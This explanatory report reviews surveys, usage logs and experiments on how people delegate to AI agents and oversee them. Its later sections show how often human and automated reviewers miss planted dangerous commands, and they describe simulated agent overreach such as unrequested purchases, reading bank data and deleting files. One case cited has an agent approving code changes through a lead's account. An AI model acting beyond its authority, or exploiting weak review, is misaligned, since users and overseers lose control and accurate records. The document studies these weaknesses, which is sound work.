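Jotform, which makes online forms, describes this change in that report. It put an agent on its website to answer customers' questions, and about 20 customer-service employees stopped answering customers and began reading the agent's conversations instead. They looked for recurring requests and gave the agent new tools to handle them. The employees still review the agent's work, but they do it after the customer has received an answer, to improve later answers. This is closer to sampled review than to approval, though Jotform's chief executive does not say whether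 the employees pick conversations at random.

Advanced adopters also keep people in the decision for much of their work. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, analysed 2,102 responses to a survey by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG. Among organisations that use agents extensively, 79% are investing in AI that generates insights for a human decision-maker, and 54%, the highest share at any stage of adoption, are investing in AI that decides and carries out the decision. These shares add up to 133%, so at least 33% of extensive adopters are investing in both. The question was about investment, so the answers do not show how many decisions AI makes.

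Chandra Kapireddy, formerly head of generative AI at Truist Bank, told Ransbotham and colleagues that the bank used AI with or without a person in the loop, depending on the risk. The survey also provides some evidence that responsibility does not disappear as agents spread. Among extensive adopters, 39% said their use of AI leads to more human accountability for decisions, compared with 28% of organisations with no plans for agents.

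According to the same report, leading organisations expect to change how they are governed, "with expectations that AI systems will have decision-making authority growing 250%". That figure is not specific to advanced adopters. Ten per cent of all respondents agree that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 35% expect this in three years, a rise of 25 percentage points, or 250%. The survey did not measure how much authority AI has.

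Other fast adopters seem to review less in every sense. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 American technology-company leaders. They said that 52% of AI initiatives in individual departments operate without formal approval or oversight, and 78% said adoption is outpacing their ability to manage the risks. Approving an initiative differs from approving an agent's actions, but a company that doesn't know an initiative exists can hardly monitor its agents. The companies in Avanade's survey that deployed quickly and then lost track of permissions may be in a similar position.

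None of these surveys records how often people approve an agent's actions, though usage logs can. The surveys also can't establish whether the remaining reviewers, even experienced ones, would notice a wrong refund, which would take an experiment.

### Why trust and maturity might rise together

Controls cannot be the usual source of trust in agents if nine in ten of the leaders who trust agents with financial transactions don't have all three controls in place. Controls may still build trust where they exist, which is the simplest explanation of EY's result. An executive who has seen her company catch a wrong payment and recover the money has a reason to let agents make more payments. The higher containment rate in the 6% group fits this explanation.

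Willingness to delegate may also lead companies to install controls, rather than the reverse. A company that has decided to let an agent submit regulatory filings, for example, has a strong reason to install monitoring first. Similarly, the link between trust and implementation doesn't confirm that trust plays a crucial role in adoption, as Capgemini Research Institute says it does. Using agents may equally have raised trust, and distrustful companies may have abandoned their pilots and never reached the implementation group. SAS's results also count against trust as a requirement, because many of its respondents don't trust agents but work at companies that give them a role in decisions.

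Some respondents may also be generally optimistic and so give high ratings to their company's monitoring, agents and savings alike. This could have affected the answers of the leaders in the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey, because they rated both their own readiness and the benefits. It could also have affected the extensive adopters studied by Ransbotham and colleagues, 95% of whom said AI had improved their job satisfaction.

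General optimism about AI does not explain everything, however. Ransbotham and colleagues also asked people whether they hope, and whether they fear, that AI will do some of their current tasks in five years. People at extensive adopters were slightly less likely to hope for this than people at organisations with no plans for agents (79% against 83%), and slightly more likely to fear it (32% against 29%). General optimism would predict the opposite. Still, someone can be optimistic about their employer's competence but uneasy about their own job.

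In some surveys, the link between maturity and governance is partly built into the measure. McKinsey scores organisations for AI trust maturity on strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls for agents. Organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI average 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. Governance is part of the score, so clear ownership probably accounts for some of that difference. The average score also rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, but the two years are not directly comparable because McKinsey added the agent controls only in the second year. Only about 30% of organisations reach level three or higher on those controls, so adding them may well have held the 2026 average down.

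EY's comparison avoids the problem because its definition of the chain of control does not include trust, but it depends on organisations describing their own controls accurately. EY says that the category is not an audit and does not establish whether the controls are effective. Capgemini's survey of 1,100 executives is a reason for caution about such self-descriptions, because 46% of organisations had governance policies for AI but most seldom followed them.

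A company's size and budget could raise both its trust in AI and the quality of its controls, without the trust or the controls causing the other. McKinsey found that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI have higher maturity scores and are much more likely to report a substantial effect on profit. It concludes that such spending helps create value, but companies that can spend this much tend to be large and to spend heavily on the rest of their AI work too. Help Net Security reports that in Avanade's survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% of larger companies. If larger companies in EY's sample also have better controls, their size may account for some of the difference in trust.

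Country may matter as well. The leaders EY surveyed came from 25 countries, and EY did not weight the results. The public in India or Brazil delegates to AI more readily than the public in most of Europe, and executives may differ in the same way. If the 6% group includes many leaders from countries like India or Brazil, it would show more trust even if controls had no effect. The group has 105 people, or about four per country, which is too few to compare leaders within the same country.

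The organisations behind these surveys benefit more from some of the explanations than from others. EY, McKinsey, BCG and Capgemini all advise companies on adopting AI, so a finding that well-governed companies trust agents more and save more money is good for their business. Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato sponsored the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*). Workato sells software for what it calls enterprise orchestration, which means connecting a company's systems so that agents can work across them. In the survey's readiness groups, 21% of leaders had implemented orchestration, compared with 1% of laggards. Workato's chief information officer concludes in a foreword that orchestration is the foundation of trust in agents, but the survey doesn't compare levels of trust between companies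 with and without it.

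## What usage logs show about experienced and new users

Usage logs measure reliance directly, while the surveys mostly measured trust. The most detailed published figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer types a request, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands on her computer. Until August 2026, the agent asked most users for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, but they could turn these requests off.

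Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by their number of sessions with the agent, counting only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The researchers could not read the transcripts because of privacy rules, so they used a Claude model for any measure that needed judgement, such as task complexity.

Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the user approved no action individually. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

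Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it runs and interrupting when something goes wrong. New users seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval.

### Whether experienced users are really monitoring

Auto-approval could raise the interruption rate even if users watch no more closely, because interrupting becomes the only way to stop an action. For example, users at every level of experience might interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in all others. If both kinds of session average the same number of turns and 20% of sessions are auto-approved, the overall rate is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5%. If 40% are auto-approved, it is 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9%. These overall rates match Anthropic's figures.

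A gap of 20 points between the two kinds of session seems too large to be the whole explanation, so experienced users probably interrupt more often in at least one of them. But Anthropic notes that they may also be doing harder work, which would need more human input.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and stopped the agent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they already had enough help to carry on alone. A user who stops a slow agent is watching it, but may be paying attention to how long it takes rather than to the commands it runs. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the logs don't show whether they were following the work during those turns.

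Agents requested approval by default at the time, which accounts for some of the rise in auto-approval. New users had to learn how to turn the requests off, and some would presumably have chosen auto-approval on the first day.

Dissatisfied users also leave the data. For example, 100 new users might include 20 who auto-approve everything and 80 who approve each action. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed a setting. The real difference in departures is probably smaller, but people who distrust the agent or hate the constant requests have more reason to quit. Those who stayed were also unusually heavy users. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February 2026 had averaged about five a day since September. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would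 show how much they changed.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This count is per session and the customer data is per turn, so the two don't contradict each other, but the decline suggests that experience doesn't inevitably lead to more interruption.

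Monitoring also gets harder as people run more agents. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the heaviest users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more likely to run long tasks and several agents at once. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, gives OpenAI's figures for the week ending 11 June 2026. Among individual customers, 63.9% never ran two agents at the same time, while 28.6% of OpenAI's workers ran five or more. Workers at the 99th percentile accumulated 71 hours of agent running time a day. Someone who watched one agent at a time for eight hours would see about 11% of that.

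### Correcting the agent after it has finished

Programmers correct an agent after it stops far more often than they interrupt it, according to an independent set of logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting the result or reporting that it didn't work. Both rates were fairly stable between January and September 2026.

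The 46% is approximate, because a small language model labelled the messages, and it matched human judgements of what counts as pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. Still, the roughly tenfold difference suggests that much of the oversight in these sessions consists of reviewing results, which Anthropic's two measures, auto-approval and interruption, don't capture.

Reviewing results suits programming because code on the programmer's own computer usually does no harm until she releases it, and she can test it first. If an online shop's refund agent makes a mistake, a correction at the end of the turn comes after the money has been sent. Anthropic similarly says that the shift away from approval may be slower, or take another form, where checking an agent's output requires as much expertise as producing it.

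### Longer turns and the agent's own questions

The longest turns in Claude Code became much longer between the start of October 2025 and early January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about six weeks.

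Anthropic notes that turn length grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, and infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That inference is reasonable, but the growth shows little about experienced users. A turn can also be long because a test takes half an hour to run, and the users, their tasks and the product all changed during those months.

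Sometimes the agent stops and hands control back to the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

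In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two studies may be counting different things. Baumann and colleagues seem to count uses of a specific tool for asking questions, while Anthropic's reasons for stopping include gathering test results, which doesn't really involve asking what the user wants. Until the counts are comparable, it's hard to know how far users can rely on the agent to say when it is unsure.

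### Experience and expertise

Experience with a tool differs from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how expert the user seemed at the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent typically took about five actions after a message from a novice and about twelve after a message from an expert. Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

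Experts therefore hand over more of the execution, and the study also found that their sessions succeed more often. They may also be better at checking the agent's work, but the study can't establish this because the model's expertise ratings depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify and how often they corrected it.

Experienced users of Claude's ordinary chat service delegate less than newer users do. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced group handed over a task with little back-and-forth in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users, and worked through repeated revisions in 28.2%, compared with 24.5% (Business Data Solutions, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5*, 2026).

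Anthropic says these results cast doubt on its earlier suggestion that experienced users would automate more. It also warns that the data omit people who signed up a year ago and have since left. The chat findings are evidence against a general rule that people delegate more as they gain experience with AI. They and the Claude Code findings can both hold, since a programmer can switch off approval for file edits and still argue about every result.

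### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for most Claude Code users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that many users click through without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may well be right. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse another 3% for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different command. A user who catches every dangerous request will approve 96.9% of all requests, compared with 97% for a user who catches none. When nearly all requests are safe, as Anthropic agrees they probably are, the approval rate barely depends on whether users pay attention.

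An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can approve requests at just as high a rate. OpenAI tested Codex's reviewer on requests from its own staff to act outside the agent's restricted workspace, and it approved 99.1% of them. Staff had apparently already approved the requests in the sample, so the result is also mild evidence that their approvals were sensible. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous. One way is to plant some, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

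Some direct evidence of inattention comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. Participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to the study, repeated approval should therefore not be taken as evidence that a user wants the same decision made for her in future.

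Users reject 39% of plans, which they would hardly do without reading them. But a plan has more in it to disagree with than a single action does, and rejecting one is often just a way to ask for changes, so a rejection rate thirteen times as high doesn't mean users are thirteen times as careful with plans. The pattern is similar in *SWE-chat*, where presenting a finished plan makes up 0.1% of the agent's tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts. Some of those interruptions are presumably rejected plans, in which case part of what researchers count as monitoring is plan approval.

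### Standing permissions

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking for approval, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, which can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command, because a Python program can itself delete files or send them elsewhere.

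Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. On the first reading, about 48% of users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands, and on the second, about 24%. Either way, many people who wrote a rule to save clicks may have permitted much more than they meant to.

At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 25% figure is broadly in line with the February study, although users may turn the checks back on during a session.

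These habits also affect the 97% approval rate. The agent never asks for approval in sessions without checks, so the users most inclined to approve everything are under-represented. Standing rules also remove many routine requests. Both effects should raise the refusal rate among the remaining requests, but users still approve nearly all of them.

### Whether the trust was deserved

Approval logs don't show whether the approved actions were right. The success rate among Anthropic's staff doubled, which is relevant, but a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

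Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan the code for known security weaknesses. They found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 added lines where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, 0.15 where people and the agent shared the writing, and 0.12 where people wrote it all. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all the code or part of it, so frequent correction did not prevent the extra weaknesses. The kinds of project may differ between these groups, and a single rule about how projects refer to outside components accounts for a third of all the weaknesses found.

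A logged approval may not come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial-technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, so an analyst counting approvals would have credited them to the lead.

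### Agents that organisations deploy

Individual programmers' habits may not carry over to organisations, which decide for many people and are accountable to customers for the results. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that fewer than 1% of consumers use agentic tools like Codex, compared with 17% of people inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. It attributes the gap mainly to how well an organisation supports the use of these tools.

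Organisations also tend to limit how much their agents do without a person stepping in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The survey covered 86 systems in live use or pilot, in fields including finance and health care. Among the 60 systems with an answer on this point, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% carried out fewer than five. These figures come from builders' reports rather than logs, and many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025.

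Each message from a Claude Code user sets off about ten actions on average, so a ten-step limit is not obviously stricter than what those users allow, although the two studies may define a step differently. The larger difference is who sets the limit. A programmer using Claude Code can let the agent run for an hour whenever she likes, while in 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent chose only how to carry out each one.

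When the researchers included prototypes and research systems, the agents took more steps before a person intervened. This reverses the pattern among Claude Code users, who let the agent do more as they gain experience. An organisation that moves from prototype to live use has real customers and risks real losses, so it has good reason to tighten control even as it gets to know the agent better. However, the survey compared different systems at one time, and ambitious prototypes may never reach deployment.

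Data from companies that build their own agents on Claude are less precise. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of almost a million individual tool calls. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. These are upper estimates, since the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a company may also review the agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so a later review could still have been useful for most of them.

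Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed review work selectively. In at least two of them, one automating insurance claims and the other helping cloud engineers, a model gives each response a confidence score. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest.

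## Experiments on what makes people hand a decision to an agent

Usage logs show how often people let an agent act, but not what would make them let it act more or less. To learn that, researchers have to vary the agent or the task and see how people respond. The recent studies are small, with between 20 and 289 participants, and two used only university students. Several measured how much people said they trusted an agent rather than whether they handed it a decision.

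Researchers have tested or compared these conditions:

| Condition | What differs between situations | Connection with the agent's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the agent fail | Whether people have watched it make mistakes | Direct evidence, if the next task is similar |
| Prior success | How often it was right before | Direct evidence, if the next task is similar |
| Chance to edit or veto | Whether people can change a forecast, plan or action | Better results only if people spot the errors |
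| Explanation | Whether people can see how the system works | Helpful only if it lets people tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Stakes | How much a mistake matters | None, though mistakes cost more |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the action | None, though mistakes are harder to repair |
| Privacy | How much personal information the agent sees | None, since an accurate agent can still expose data |

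A condition can be a good reason to keep human approval even if it is unrelated to the agent's reliability. For example, someone may sensibly want to approve an irreversible payment even if the agent is almost never wrong.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied these choices before language-model agents existed. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it outperformed a human, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that participants in that study saw different combinations of advice from a human and an algorithm, then bet on one of the two. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes 2019 work by Logg and colleagues that found the opposite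 tendency, algorithm appreciation, in other settings, where people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's.

In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accepted an algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated this test with 180 participants. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The option to adjust made people more comfortable with the model but gave them no better evidence that it was accurate.

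In the same experiment, 63.9% of participants chose the model when they could see how it worked, and 60.2% chose it when they could not. That difference could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also have missed a real effect of ten percentage points. The experiment gives little sign that better explanations would change what people choose, although decision-makers in SAS's survey named poor explanations as their main reason for overriding AI.

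### Prior success and failure

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people respond to an AI system's record. Their 240 American participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

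After each round, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers compared each change in the estimate with the change that probability theory recommends:

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the accuracy expected beforehand, *n* is the weight of the starting expectation, measured in past outcomes, and *t* is the number of outcomes seen so far. Suppose someone expects 60% accuracy, gives that expectation the weight of nine outcomes, and sees a wrong first answer. The recommended change is (0 − 0.6) / (9 + 1) = −0.06, so she should then expect 54%. Participants changed their expectations by about half the recommended amount, which would leave her at about 57%.

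These participants reacted too weakly to the AI's record overall, whereas algorithm aversion would imply an overreaction to its mistakes. However, the estimate combines successes with failures, so a failure may still have counted for more than a success.

Participants also carried their expectations into unrelated tasks. Someone who ended one task expecting 10 points more accuracy began the next expecting about 3 points more. An employee who has seen an online shop's agent write excellent replies may similarly expect too much of its refund decisions.

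A 10-point rise in the accuracy participants expected from the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in their self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%, each with the other held constant. Participants delegated least on grammar, where the AI was worst, so their choices followed its reliability to some extent. But they saw the correct answer after every round, and few people who use an agent at work get feedback that quickly or clearly.

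### Editing the plan and approving the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an agent that writes a plan and then carries it out. The study assigned 248 online participants to four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants did the same six tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date, but the comparison between groups is still useful.

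Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the group with no control, their answers had little to do with what happened:

| Task | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs in which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit-card bill | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | 94% | 95% |
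| Book return flights | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

Having control did not significantly change how much people trusted the agent, or how well their trust matched the results. Its effect on performance depended on the task. Approving each action raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%, because some people noticed the wrong itinerary. Editing the plan raised success on the currency task from 0% to 10%, but lowered it on the alarm task from 95% to 75%, because some people spoiled a correct plan. Average success was 54% with no control and 56% with both kinds of control, which was not a statistically significant difference. People with more control also found the work more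 demanding.

This result complicates the older finding that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. But He and colleagues did not let participants choose whether to use the agent, so their results show only that control over an agent doesn't reliably increase trust or improve outcomes once people are using it.

In a study of home medication, people generally preferred a system that saved effort but still let them correct it. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when someone takes them. One asked for confirmation before recording, one recorded automatically but offered an undo button, and one did everything automatically with no routine undo. The 53 participants rated the fully automatic version lower on trust, autonomy and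 satisfaction, although it was less interruptive. All three versions used the same recognition process, so differences in accuracy do not explain the ratings. But the fully automatic version also started recognition by itself, so the missing undo button may not account for all of the difference.

### Stakes and reversibility

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, tested how students at Virginia Tech responded to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They surveyed 64 students and selected 20 who varied in their experience of AI and their preferences about control. All 20 were computer-science undergraduates, and none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Each received $20 for a session of about 45 minutes.

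The students used the agent to find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check an assignment before submission. The documents were fictional, and the email came from a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.10 for the email and 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. The gap was larger for how much students wanted the agent to ask before acting, which was 4.65 for the email and 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Both differences were statistically significant. Students agreed more about which tasks they wanted to approve than about which tasks they trusted the agent with. Agreement in how they ranked the tasks was 0.44 for approval and 0.20 for trust, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

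The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the schedule. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and suggest that irreversibility combined with visibility to other people does. Their explanation is plausible, but in the assignment check the agent only identified the right file and never submitted it, so students could check its answer before anything happened. The email was the only task in which the agent did something irreversible. The study therefore can't show how students would react to a high-stakes action by the agent itself, or whether they minded the irreversibility more than the professor seeing the result. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected the ratings.

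Another student experiment, which recorded behaviour, found no such caution. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a website-management program. Fifty had an AI assistant that could do the tasks, and half of those were told to use it as much as possible. Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, about the same as for lookup tasks, and 0.25 per update task. The differences between task types were not statistically significant.

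About half of the variation in how much students used the assistant came from differences between individuals, which suggests that a person's general habits matter a great deal. The test of risk was weak, and Dizon and colleagues call its result inconclusive. The students were deleting records in an experimental program, where they presumably had little to lose, and a count of messages can't show whether they gave more careful instructions for deletions.

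### Wrong output or exceeded authority

Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to mean being unhappy that an agent acted without permission, even though it did the work well. In the email task, all 20 students said it was a risk that the agent did not ask for confirmation before sending, and 18 wanted a preview. They rated the agent's success at 3.70 out of 5, and most considered the email adequate or good. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them. The researchers conclude that the regret came from the agent exceeding its authority rather than from wrong output.

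The comments support this, but the study didn't measure regret directly. After each task, the survey asked students for the most confusing or risky aspect, so even a satisfied student might name a fault. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, and its quality may explain some of the drop in trust.

It's also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority, because the students' task was to have it write and *send* an email. One student acknowledged having told it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Approving only the plan may therefore leave people uncomfortable with irreversible actions. For example, an employee might approve a plan to refund forty customers but still want to see the list before the agent issues the refunds.

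People ask for such approval much less often when nothing prompts them to think about it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They asked about hypothetical tasks and invited people open to some automation to describe how the AI should work. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The Virginia Tech students had just watched an agent send an email without asking, which probably drew their attention to the missing approval.

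### Privacy and experience

Each of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents considered nine of 45 tasks. They wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health, which was also among the areas where they worried most about privacy. But after the researchers adjusted for trust, type of task and other factors, privacy concern no longer predicted how much automation people wanted. Privacy may still matter, because people who worry about their data may trust the agent less, and adjusting for trust would hide that effect.

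Trust was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust went with about half a point more desired automation, both on five-point scales. Having used AI for the same task before went with only 0.16 points more. The link with experience could mean that using AI makes people more willing to delegate, or that people who like delegating try AI sooner.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants with more experience of automatic assistants reported more trust in the agent, but their trust matched its actual results slightly less well (a correlation of −0.20).

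People can also become comfortable with an AI system long before they have evidence about its reliability. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system that helps researchers find, select and summarise the studies on a question and requires a person to confirm its work at several points. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 participants (35%) rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 gave a lower rating. The researchers interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept the output unchecked.

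Nobody had completed a full literature review, and the study did not measure the accuracy of the summaries, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the trust was deserved. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust it more, which the researchers attribute partly to a general attitude towards AI. High trust was less common among participants who identified as researchers (30%) than among the others (43.5%), but the sample was so small that this gap could easily be due to chance.

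## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch agents' errors

Approval protects people only if they refuse the actions they should. Researchers can test this by planting errors in an agent's work and measuring how often people catch them. In three experiments from 2026, catch rates ranged from about 14% to about 60%.

Psychologists have studied similar work since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth examined radar operators in the British air force. After half an hour of watching for rare signals, the operators lost 10 to 15% of their efficiency. Mackworth recreated the task with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in small jumps and occasionally made a double jump. People missed more double jumps as the session went on. Psychologists call this loss of attention over time the vigilance decrement.

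Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who isn't tired. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about algorithmic advice in hiring, traces the idea to studies of aviation and healthcare. It quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define the bias as relying on automated cues instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. People may then miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error) or follow the system's bad advice (a commission error), as when an employee pays a wrong refund because an agent recommended it.

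*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people also tend to monitor a system less closely when it is highly reliable, and that researchers have observed this complacency in experts as well as novices. As an agent improves, reviewers may therefore find its remaining errors harder to catch.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In a study it reported in August 2026, Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

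The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that auto mode would still have let 11% through. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so having both a tester and auto mode review every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

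Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. The drop may reflect attention fading over the session, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking quickly from the start.

A catch rate of 5% may be little better than no detection. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though nearly all the prompts are probably safe. If the testers refused safe commands about as often, they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one late in a session.

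Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test. The 89% is not enough to judge auto mode without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands and be useless. The testers' 13.6% is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, although a high one would only make their performance look worse.

### Overreach that people approve

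In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American participants who worked outside the software industry supervise a personal assistant agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

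One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approval of every action | Automated review with escalation | User-written rules |
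|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

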